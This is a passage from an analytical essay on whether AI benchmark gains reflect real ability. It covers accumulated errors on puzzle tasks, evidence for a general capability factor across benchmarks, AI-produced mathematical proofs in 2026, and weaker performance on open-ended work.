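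Independent mistakes don't fully explain Apple's results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If that means 95% of attempts, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%, and it should have solved around 66% of the eight-disk puzzles. It solved almost none, so its accuracy per move must have fallen as the puzzle grew. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also finds that models' accuracy per step changes over a long task.

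Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. To choose each token, a model has to give the right weight to earlier parts of the text. In long, repetitive tasks, many of those parts are similar, and small errors in the weights can add up until the model picks a wrong token. These errors tend to point in the same direction, so they grow faster than independent ones would. In a simple case, where there are two ways to go wrong, their formula for accuracy becomes

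a = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)),

where c is the length of the task and r measures the noise. Suppose c is the number of moves and r is 1/10,000, a value chosen only for illustration. Accuracy is then almost 100% for 31 moves, 46% for 127, 14% for 255 and 1% for 1,023. This drop is much closer to what the Apple team saw.

Raju and Netrapalli tested their general formula on eight tasks, such as reversing lists and long chains of arithmetic, using three reasoning models and about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. They also found some signs that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. They present accumulated error as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

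Shojaee and colleagues reject the related explanation that models fail on long answers because they normally choose each token partly at random, which gives them more chances to choose badly. When the researchers removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1, it still failed at eight disks and did slightly worse than with it. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which can occur even when a model always picks its most probable token.

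A small error rate per move can't explain the failures on short crossing puzzles. With 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete 11 crossings 99% of the time. To succeed only 5% of the time, it would have to get almost one move in four wrong. In one case with two pairs, Claude sent both actors across together and then got the rule itself wrong, treating this legal position as a problem.

The Apple team suspects that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing, since solutions to larger versions are probably rare online. That would fit Marcus's argument better than anything about Tower of Hanoi does, but nobody has checked it against the training data. Mistakes also don't explain why models wrote less as puzzles became harder. Lawsen's suggestion that the models cut long answers short fits that finding better, at least for Tower of Hanoi.

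### Newer models and older weaknesses

Evidence on more recent models is limited, but it shows improvement on planning with blocks. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at rearranging towers of blocks, and cites comparable results for GPT-5. Gemini still did well when the researchers disguised the problem, so it is less likely to have relied on familiar wording. It also used steadily more tokens as problems required more steps, whereas the models in Apple's study used fewer as puzzles became harder.

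The paper takes this as a sign that Gemini searches the tower systematically, following each block to the ones that depend on it. Summaries of the model's reasoning fit that description, though they may not show everything that produced its answers. The result doesn't show how Gemini 3.0 Pro would do on Tower of Hanoi or the crossings with four and five pairs.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews research on tasks ranging from logic to social judgement and physical planning. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: fundamental failures, which come from a model's design or training and affect many tasks; limitations in particular fields; and inconsistent answers to slightly altered questions.

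Several of the fundamental failures occur on tasks that look easy. Models may know two facts but fail to combine them, and they do worse as the number of facts grows. Models, including some reasoning models, also miscount. They often get the middle digits wrong when multiplying large numbers. They are also much more prone than people to let earlier information interfere with later updates. That weakness would matter in Tower of Hanoi, where the disks' positions keep changing, although the survey doesn't make this connection.

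Not all of these failures are evidence of a weakness shared by all neural networks. For example, a model with the reversal curse learns "A is B" but fails to infer "B is A". Researchers found this in GPT-style models, which learn by predicting the next word, but not in BERT, which learns from the words on both sides of a gap, so in this case the direction of training seems to matter more than the use of a neural network. Writing out intermediate steps also helps models combine facts, so some failures depend on whether a model can reason before it answers.

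The survey is better evidence of which problems researchers have found than of which ones remain. Many of the studies it cites tested GPT-4 or earlier models, and its newer examples include o1 and o3-mini, which also predate GPT-5. The survey was designed to collect failures, so it can't show how often models succeed. It describes both sides of the Apple dispute, the collapse and Lawsen's criticism, without resolving it. Song and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent collection of known failures and testing each new model on it, which would show whether a weakness has disappeared or researchers have stopped looking for it.

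## Whether benchmarks share one underlying capability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, which is one of the main reasons for thinking that the gains are real. If scores came mostly from memorising separate tests, a high score on one would be a poor guide to scores on the others. For example, memorising the answers to a chemistry exam would not help a model on a test of software repair.

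Epoch AI measured this using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 again means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. In a ranking of five models, swapping first with second and fourth with fifth gives 0.8. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A test in another field therefore predicts how models will rank nearly as well as a test in the same field. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and with so few, a correlation of 0.7 or more arises by chance about 12% of the time. But chance is unlikely to explain a median this high across more than 100 pairs.

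Other researchers found the same pattern in different data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports that, across 84 models, 131 of 133 benchmarks correlated positively with a single underlying dimension. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one dimension accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Psychologists call such a dimension a general factor. Charles Spearman proposed one in 1904 after noticing that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026).

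### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gives each model a single number based on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have results on only some of them, so the index uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

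where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability increases. Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores, so nobody has to decide which benchmarks are hard.

The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen 17 or 18 points in the 15 months after GPT-5, but it rose 24.

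Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty (D), 145.4, but different slopes (α). WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. GPT-5 has a capability (C) of 150, so for WeirdML α(C − D) is 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.368, and the model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.368)) ≈ 59%. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

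| Model | Index | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 23% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI clearly separates Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, but it would be almost useless for comparing Claude Fable 5.2 with anything stronger, because both would score near the maximum. The index avoids this problem by relying on harder benchmarks as models improve.

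Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where they fitted the formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They chose a single number to represent each model's capabilities for simplicity, though they say it "of course" can't capture them fully. The formula fit fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

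Ho and colleagues also used their capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models with known time horizons, and it explained 85% of the variation among the rest, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This suggests that the estimates reflect more than the particular tests that went into them, although both measures rise with release date and would therefore correlate anyway. Epoch AI also warns that developers can train for the benchmarks in the index, which would inflate the capability estimates for their models.

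### Principal components and "Claudiness"

The index assumes one dimension. Principal component analysis can show whether more are needed to describe the data. It gives each benchmark a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores, choosing the weights so that the totals capture as much of the variation among models as possible. These totals are the first component. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

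If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, and r isn't negative, the first component captures a share of the variation equal to

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in scores across five uncorrelated benchmarks, and 76% if every pair has a correlation of 0.7. This share therefore means little without the number of benchmarks.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captured about half the variation in the data behind the index. Its weights were positive on every benchmark listed, so models that did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the others. The second component had positive weights for tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights for tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The analyst was unsure how to interpret this until a colleague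 said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

This "Claudiness" was barely distinguishable from random noise. Epoch AI had also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the data look more orderly than they are. But two other results support a second dimension. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark involving images. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* reports that two dimensions predicted withheld scores better than one or three did.

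### Models from different years

Correlations can also be high because researchers compare old models with new ones. Suppose six models have these scores, which are invented:

| Model's year | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 | 34 |
| 2023 | 32 | 30 |
| 2023 | 34 | 32 |
| 2025 | 80 | 84 |
| 2025 | 82 | 80 |
| 2025 | 84 | 82 |

Within each year, the correlation between the benchmarks is −0.5, so models better at one tend to be worse at the other. Across all six models, it is 0.99. Epoch AI warns that its own figures have this problem. For example, the models with METR time horizons range from a 2019 version of GPT-2 to 2025's Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way.

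Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half of the scores were missing. For the 19 models with results on all of MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA and HumanEval (a programming test), the first component captured 90% of the variation. He then tried to measure the effect of release date by subtracting the part of each score that it predicted. The first component still captured 77% of the remaining variation, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively.

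Release dates therefore explain only part of the general factor. They may explain somewhat more than this calculation implies, because Krakauer removed a straight-line trend, but benchmark scores usually rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

The title of his paper refers to changes in the factor over time. He divided the models into four periods and analysed their scores on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval separately for each period.

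| Period | Models | Share captured by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, the factor peaked when all the companies relied on larger models and more data. It weakened as they began to specialise in different ways, through reasoning models, tools and extra training on code. He argues that AI is developing towards a variety of abilities rather than a single general intelligence.

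The evidence for a general factor in Krakauer's data is stronger than the evidence for its decline. In both middle periods, the first component captured far more variance than it would by chance, even though the models in each were released only months apart. But he doesn't directly test whether the drop from 92% to 80% is larger than chance would produce, and with seven or eight models it may not be. Four models are too few for any test against chance, and no second component passed such a test in any period. Saturation could also cause a decline without any specialisation. As models approach full marks on MMLU or GSM8K, the differences between their scores shrink and depend more on chance, which lowers the correlations between benchmarks.

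He also reports that most pairs of benchmarks correlated negatively after he removed the first component, which he interprets as a sign that models trade one ability off against another. But the method more or less guarantees this result. When the component weights the benchmarks nearly equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a model that scores above what the component predicts on one benchmark must score below it on another. With five benchmarks, the average correlation should be around −1/4, and he found −0.24. The pairs that still correlated positively are more informative. These were MATH with GPQA and GSM8K with HumanEval, which may reflect a difference between hard reasoning and routine procedures.

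### Model size as a common cause

Large models usually do better than small ones on almost everything, so a general factor might just reflect size. Kearns (2025) tested this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 varied tasks, including detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of parameters, so scores on different tasks were still substantially correlated among models of similar size.

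The thesis compares two ways of modelling capability. Latent factor models, which come from psychology, treat scores as the result of a few hidden abilities plus error:

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's scores, f is its abilities, L records how much each task depends on each ability, and e is the error peculiar to each task. Scaling laws, which come from computer science, instead predict performance from quantities such as a model's size. Kearns argues that latent factor models mistake size for an ability, while scaling-law methods neglect errors in the tests, and proposes a hybrid in which size influences the hidden abilities.

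An ordinary latent factor model produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks had in common. In the hybrid, which also included model size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a single dominant factor. However, the hybrid also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped relationship between size and performance. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Rescaling was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor. This is a reason to doubt that the data contain exactly one factor, but it isn't evidence that the factor was really size.

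In a second experiment, Kearns withheld each task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it. Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. A scaling-law method that used principal components of the other 18 tasks reduced this to 1.47, and the hybrid reduced it to 1.16. The difference between these two methods could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Both did far better than size alone, so results on other tasks evidently contain information about a model's abilities that its parameter count doesn't.

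Size also doesn't compete with capability as an explanation for scores in the way that memorised answers do. If making a model larger gives it a general ability, scores will rise with size because of that ability, and controlling for size will remove part of what the researcher wants to measure.

### One ability or many

A factor that remains after corrections for date and size could come from many separate abilities that developers improve together. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" possibility. Similarly, a school that hires better teachers in every subject will see its marks in French and physics rise together, even though French lessons teach no physics. In the "deep" alternative, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them.

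Benchmark scores would look much the same whether models have one underlying capability or many separately trained ones, because companies want models that can do many things and can afford to train for all of them. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. This would be less necessary if one ability determined performance on every task, though they might do it even if such training carried over well to other tasks.

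The correlations are therefore good evidence that scores don't come mostly from questions that leaked one test at a time. They are weaker evidence against training aimed at many tests at once, because the practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older models, for example, would raise scores on MMLU and GSM8K together.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on unusual tasks and checking whether the results follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for them. Whether the factor is deep or contingent matters most for new kinds of work. If it is deep, a model with a high index should do well on tasks that nobody trained it for. If it is contingent, developers will have to work on each improvement separately.

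Even a deep factor need not amount to understanding. Krakauer distinguishes the fact that scores correlate from the theory that a single mental capacity causes the correlation, which he notes psychologists still dispute for people. Some argue that different tests draw on overlapping smaller processes, which would be enough to produce the correlations. He also cites a study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac, who found a general factor but preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A general factor supports the claim that a model succeeds reliably across many kinds of task, but provides little information about how it does so.

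### People on the same scale

A general factor also describes only how models differ from one another. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) points out that these methods can't detect an ability that no benchmark tests, or one on which models hardly differ. If every model were equally bad at counting letters, that weakness would not appear in any component, however serious it was.

Including people in the comparison can expose such abilities. In the index's formula, a test-taker with a higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were much easier for people than for GPT-5. On the hardest set of GPQA questions, educated people answering outside their own field scored about 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing and far below GPT-5 pro. The formula therefore can't fit both results with a single capability number for an ordinary person.

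In August 2026, researchers added nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, to a version of the index. They replaced its single capability with four: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks as an agent, and answering the kinds of questions found in older benchmarks. Each benchmark could depend on all four to different degrees. This version predicted withheld scores much better than a single-capability version did.

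On scientific knowledge, the best models probably ranked above every human group, including the committees. Specialists answered 81% of the GPQA questions correctly, compared with 95% for the best model. These tests favor factual knowledge across a whole field, which few people have, so higher scores don't show that models are better at research. On long tasks, the best models performed about as well as skilled non-specialists. The older question-answering benchmarks allowed no useful comparison because nobody had run most of them on current models.

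On abstract puzzles, by contrast, the best models appeared to be ahead of the average person but behind experts. That estimate is uncertain because only 6% of the possible scores were available. To get a stable answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as non-specialists at every skill, and that new versions of a model tend to improve. Even then, the best models came out below the average person in four of the ten runs. The estimate is probably also out of date, since the best scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose steeply between July and December.

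## New mathematics and practical work as evidence

Heavy training for many tests at once could produce a general factor, but a model can't have memorised the answer to a question that nobody had answered, such as the proof of a theorem that had defeated every mathematician who tried. People who believed that benchmark gains reflected real ability had few examples of models answering such questions when GPT-5 came out, but hundreds by the end of 2026.

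The argument fails if somebody had already answered the question without the testers knowing. This was common with the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website tracking them changed 111 from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, although mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI faced a backlash after some of its researchers promoted mathematical breakthroughs by GPT-5, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Over the following months, AI tools helped settle about 100 Erdős problems. Scientific American described most of that help as "a kind of souped-up literature search", but in at least two cases a model constructed an original proof with little human input.

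First Proof, a test from February 2026, avoided this difficulty. Leading mathematicians chose ten research problems that they had solved but not yet published, so they could mark the models' answers against solutions that no model could have seen. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. Harvey's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved five of the ten. Less than a year earlier, most leading models had scored below 5% on olympiad proofs.

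### The results of 2026

An existing solution to a famous problem is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reports that the conjecture had been open since 1946. In July, an Anthropic model settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, and others had verified the result by the next morning, according to Fortune (2026).

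In September, an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was the second of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems to be solved. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that there were rumours about the proof's origins and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Outsiders usually have to rely on a company's account of what material it gave a model, so results on many problems are better evidence than any single result.

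OpenAI published the results of such a run on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which announced 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's own breakdown, cited in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

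OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two depended on it.

Later that month, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions can all be true together. Each condition involves three yes-or-no variables, for example "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2^n combinations to try, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. Better algorithms could take fewer steps, but the number would still grow exponentially.

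OpenAI's refutation, released on 26 October, showed that the exponent can grow more slowly than n. It came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Two companies' models reached the same surprising conclusion, which makes a lucky accident less likely. Much of the existing literature had assumed the opposite, so the models could not have taken the conclusion from that work.

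djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the overall pace by ranking open problems according to how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The count includes problems that people solved with a lot of help from AI, so it measures what mathematicians and models achieved together.

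### The zeros of the zeta function

The strongest October result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes are below a number x. The size of its error depends on the points where the zeta function equals zero. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these points all lie in a vertical strip of the plane, with horizontal positions between 0 and 1. The hypothesis states that they all lie on the strip's centre line, at ½.

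The further the zeros can stray from the centre line, the larger the error can be. If no zero lies to the right of position Θ, the error is at most roughly

x^Θ.

Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a sliver along the edge of the strip, and the sliver narrows with height, so they couldn't prove a bound of this form for any Θ below 1. OpenAI's model proved that no zero lies to the right of 7/8. The zeros are symmetrical about the centre line, so none lies to the left of 1/8 either, and the proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip.

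For example, there are about 10^38 primes below 10^40. Ignoring smaller factors, the new bound limits the formula's error to about (10^40)^(7/8) = 10^35, or 0.1% of the total. The full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^20.

The proof is 199 pages long. According to Leech and colleagues, it introduces a new sieve, which is a method of counting numbers by filtering out those with certain factors. The paper describes its main contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues quote one commentator who judged the proof's originality as "nothing much", and the mathematician Frank Calegari, who thought nobody had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Both judgements can be right, because familiar methods can lead to a result that nobody expected from them.

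The result is also unusually easy to trust. A computer can check that a Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but people still have to check that the statement means what mathematicians intend. Here the statement is nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mismatch. About 42% of the October results had complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in general matched the original problems.

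Six weeks later, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Anthropic had reported that in August a Claude model failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros that satisfy it from 41.6% to 67.2%. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the day after the announcement.

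### What a success rate of 9% shows

The October model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%, and fully solved about 234, or 5.9%. Mathematicians had solved none of these problems, so the percentages aren't comparable to scores on an exam, where the questions have known answers that a good student should be able to find. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took the equivalent of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, at a cost of very roughly $100 to $1,000. They suspect that the result about the zeta function took far more.

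Guessing can't explain these successes, because nobody can guess a long proof. Even one correct proof of a hard theorem is strong evidence that the system could do something difficult, whereas a score of 9% on a four-option multiple-choice exam would be no evidence of ability, since guessing earns 25%. Luck is a more plausible explanation for counterexamples, since a program may stumble on a single strange object that disproves a general claim. But only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. djbinder similarly found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

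The percentage also depends on which problems are on the list. OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, and a list of harder problems would lower the rate even if the model stayed the same. *About FrontierMath*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the mathematical results up to July 2026 an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions. That is the right way to read them, because they show that AI can make such contributions but not how often it does.

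Reliability is a separate matter. A model that solves one problem in eleven is much more useful if it can reliably identify which one it has solved, because otherwise somebody has to check all eleven answers. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts and repaired 14 others (2.4% in total). That rate is low, but readers had had only four days to look for errors, and it covers only what OpenAI chose to publish. A better measure of reliability would be how many of the roughly 3,600 unsuccessful attempts ended in a false proof that the model presented as correct.

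These results rule out memorised answers as an explanation, but not training aimed at mathematics. A developer can train a model on an enormous number of proofs, just as Sutskever's student practised for 10,000 hours. The results are still a serious problem for the argument from distribution shift. Its supporters must now either limit it to fields other than mathematics or explain why problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades count as familiar.

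### Search with a proof checker

A model may not need to understand mathematics if it can try many ideas and let a computer reject the bad ones. Some systems work roughly this way. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean verifies each step. According to Backlist, what appears to be the same agent succeeded on nine of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each, and on 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The second rate, 8.9%, is close to that of OpenAI's model in October.

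However, a checker can only reject bad ideas, so much depends on where the good ones come from. If a proof needs 50 steps, and only one of 20 plausible moves at each step is right, choosing moves at random would produce the proof about once in 10^65 attempts.

| How the system chooses each step | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| It picks at random from 20 moves | 20^50 ≈ 10^65 |
| It narrows the choice to two moves | 2^50 ≈ 10^15 |
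| It picks the right move 90% of the time | 1 / 0.9^50 ≈ 194 |

This assumes that the checker looks only at complete proofs. If it could confirm each right move individually, even random picking would need only about 1,000 attempts. Lean can confirm that a step follows from earlier ones but not that it is useful, and for most open problems nobody can tell that from the step alone. A successful system must therefore be good at recognising promising steps, which in a person we would call mathematical judgement.

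Some of the 2026 results also involved less search than this explanation suggests. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, the model found its arguments first and translated them into Lean afterwards, so the formal check can't have guided the search. Finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computation at the company's prices. OpenAI may still have used a checker to train the model.

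In tests that ended in May 2025, mathematicians tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an earlier system that relied more on search, on 67 problems. It made small improvements on the best known solutions to 23, matched them on 36, and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano, told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that an expert might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. The results of late 2026 are much more significant, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from better judgement and how much from more computation.

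The same doubt applies to human discovery. Mathematicians also try many ideas, discard most of them, and rely on checking to find their mistakes, and their published papers leave out the failures. We don't conclude from this that they lack understanding, but we usually have further evidence that they understand, because a mathematician can explain why the idea works, say where it would fail, and apply it to something else.

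There is some evidence of this kind for the AI results. Within a week of the unit distance result, people had adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, so the proof contained an idea that others could use. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the October papers, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in unexpected places himself, and he told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that it appeared in "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model had evidently learned when the technique was useful as well as how to state it.

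Other proofs explain very little. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), wrote that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it as a journal editor. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, tells mathematicians that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt at a readable version, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", passed 250,000 pages.

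The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wants to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics for a related reason. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he argues that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in the October papers could use them to do many new things. A proof that nobody can follow gives mathematicians much less to build on, and it is weaker evidence that the system that produced it could explain or reuse the idea.

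### Work without an answer key

Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean to check it. Software has automatic tests, but they miss much of what makes code acceptable. Maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench Verified fixes that passed the tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, tries to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a model's changes. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison.

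That score suggests that the best model's work often falls short of what a project would accept, while models score far higher on automatically graded tests. It doesn't mean that the model is half as good as a professional. The maintainers in METR's study also rejected about a third of the human fixes they reviewed, so if Cognition's standard is similarly strict, good human programmers would score well below 100% too.

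Short benchmarks also leave out the long projects that are part of professional work. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, in which a model works alone, sometimes for weeks, to rebuild a real program from scratch. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines. The best model had scored 56% by July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). These projects are realistic in size but easier to specify than most jobs, because the original program shows what the finished one should do. A client who wants new software often can't describe it that precisely.

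People also get better at a job by doing it. Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether models do too, by having them play a complex board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. In July 2026, Epoch AI saw "little evidence of AI learning from experience". A new employee who makes a mistake in the first week can usually avoid it in the second, so a model that starts every attempt with the same weaknesses is less useful as a colleague than its exam scores suggest.

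The finding may not hold for December's models. It also seems to conflict with GPT-6 Astra's quick learning on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but ARC-AGI-3 tests learning within a single simple game, while EBR-bench tests improvement across repeated attempts at a complicated one. A model could do well on ARC-AGI-3 and poorly on EBR-bench, especially if it keeps few useful notes between attempts.

Research judgment is even harder to mark automatically. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

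These results are imprecise because they come from only 92 pairs. The standard error of a 60% score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) ≈ 5.1 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The best model may have had little or no judgement, and the newer models' lower scores needn't mean that models got worse. The gap between the best model and the human estimate is more certain, at more than three standard errors. But people scored only 77% themselves, so there is room for disagreement, and a model with good but unconventional judgement would also lose marks.

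Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan regard such differences as part of a general pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to improve quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capabilities.

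The way developers train models is a natural explanation for the gap. During reinforcement learning, a proof checker can mark millions of attempts cheaply and consistently, while experts who judge research proposals are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Part of the gap could also come from measurement. When experts agree only some of the time, even an excellent model can't get close to full marks, so the same ability produces a lower score on an open-ended task than on a theorem. Comparing models with people on the same tasks, as *TASTE* does, reduces this problem.

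If the chasm is real, it limits what the mathematical results can show. A person who can settle famous conjectures is ordinarily also a good judge of which research in their field is worth doing. In a model, the two abilities may be largely separate, so a record of new theorems is strong evidence of mathematical ability but much weaker evidence of ability in work where nobody can say exactly what counts as success.

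### Forecasts that were too low

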